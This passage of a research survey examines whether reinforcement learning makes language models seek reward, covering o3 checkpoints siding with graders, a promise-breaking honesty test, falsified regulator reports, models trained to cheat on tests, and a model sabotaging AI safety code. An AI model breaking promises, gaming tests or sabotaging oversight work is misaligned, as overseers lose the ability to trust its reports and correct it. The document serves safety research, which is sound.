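The study tested three coding habits and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Testing both directions of each conflict required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever authority opposed it. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the training documents better, the gaps between the other authorities would probably have grown too.

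The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the others. The researchers do not know why.

Choosing a quotation mark is harmless, so the paper also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
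|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Odds ratio between the two beliefs | 2.1 | 68 |

Over training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested the models only under that belief would have wrongly concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

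The difference in rates between the two beliefs is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents themselves affected behaviour. Both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything from the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

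### What the o3 comparison leaves open

A later checkpoint has had more reinforcement learning and is usually more capable. It may side with the grader because it better understands how it is scored, or because training has rewarded it more often for pleasing graders. Comparing checkpoints from the same training run cannot separate these explanations.

Later checkpoints might also reason for longer, which would give them more chances to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately explained the trend. But they studied only one training run from one family of models, and most of their tasks were short. They also ran simpler tests on two o3 checkpoints, which openly reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. These results are too close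 together to show much of a trend.

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating on tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each version with the original model. On one coding habit, swapping the beliefs shifted the original gpt-oss-120b towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The models were still the same size, so the change came from what their training had rewarded, although that training may also have improved their coding. The invented documents did not mention the tricks the models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

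In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect of reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the documents did not work well. They had to revise their own training method and documents many times to get reliable results. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to generalise from o3 to every model that learns from a grader.

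Tests by another developer give some support to the o3 trend. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's published tests of Claude Fable 5, in which the model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to game and tasks that were hard to game. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model had therefore been using what it knew about graders to score well. That alone does not show that it would side with a grader against its developer.

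### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If training can make a model seek reward, the next problem is to predict when it will. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model's behaviour.

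The basic logic of selection resembles that of evolution, where biologists use the Price equation to track how a trait spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to language models. Let *z* be how strongly one attempt at a task shows a trait, and let *w* be the weight that training gives to that attempt, with an average of w̄. Then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄.

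The first term, the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*), is called selection. It is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to get more weight. The second term is called transmission and covers changes in the trait itself. Here Δ*z* is the change within an attempt of a given kind, and E means the average.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.7 and the others earn 0.5, for an overall average of 0.52. The covariance between reward and reasoning about the grader is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. If training weights each attempt by its reward and nothing else changes, the share of attempts with such reasoning rises by 0.018 / 0.52 = 0.035, from 10 to 13.5 per cent. After seven such rounds, it would be over half. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

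If both kinds of attempt earned 0.7, the covariance would be zero and selection would stop, so Christiano's argument would not apply.

The covariance need not be causal. If a model happens to reason about graders in the same attempts where it checks its work, and the checking earns the reward, training can make both habits more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested selection on a small scale by training a model on school mathematics problems and tracking three features of its internal activity. Initially, one feature was associated with higher reward, one with lower reward and one with neither. The test trained only the later layers of the network, so the way earlier layers produced these features stayed fixed and only selection could change them. The direction in which the features moved matched their initial association with reward, although the size and path of the changes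 varied. The features were unrelated to reward tampering, so the test supports this way of accounting for selection but not any particular forecast about reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, an AI either reasons about reward on a given attempt or does not. It has a separate skill level for each approach, which rises with practice, and either approach could eventually earn the maximum reward. The final mix of the two depends on which improves faster and which gains more from practice on other tasks.

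Training in more varied environments might favour the general strategy of reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. Dividing 10,000 rounds of training among 10 environments gives a model 1,000 rounds to learn the tricks of each, while dividing them among 1,000 environments gives it only 10. If working out what a grader wants carries over perfectly from one environment to the next, the model practises that skill in all 10,000 rounds either way.

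In the simulations, reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting rate if training was varied enough. This result requires reward-seeking to earn more on average and to carry over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that reasoning about reward adds overhead, so if a model needs skill at each task anyway, training may do better to improve that skill than to add reasoning about the grader. The toy model also assumes, unrealistically according to its author, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help a model that does think about reward.

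Capability also matters here, although the main variable is the variety of training. Like Christiano, the author assumes a model intelligent enough to work out what earns reward. But ordinary skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so varied training could favour them too.

Reward-seeking does not always lead to wireheading. *Physics of RL* and Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to describe a model that aims at whatever the grader rewards. A good grader rewards good work, so the model has a reason to tamper only when tampering looks like a better route to reward. A rise in reward-seeking is therefore evidence of a growing inclination that could lead to tampering, but it does not measure tampering itself.

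### After a shortcut has paid off

Most of these tests concern whether a model takes a shortcut, but a few also show what happens when training rewards it for doing so. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's training programme. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unlike the ones in training. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

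When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. The reward for cheating was the same, so its effect on later behaviour depended partly on how the instructions described cheating.

It is unclear whether a more capable model would be harder to change in this way. Kimi K2.5 is much larger than gpt-oss-120b, and rewarding it for cheating increased its sensitivity to the grader far less. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. But the invented documents were about OpenAI, and references to its leadership may have little effect on Kimi K2.5, which another company made. The two models also had different training before they were rewarded for cheating. A proper test would give models of different capability equal access to the same shortcut, reward each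 equally often for taking it, and repeat the training several times to allow for chance.

Developers can also limit what a model learns from a shortcut, whatever the model's capability. Hu and colleagues tested a method that directs what the model learns from hacks caught by monitors into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The model still performed the intended task after the deletion, and the method could prevent even hacks that the monitors had missed. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.
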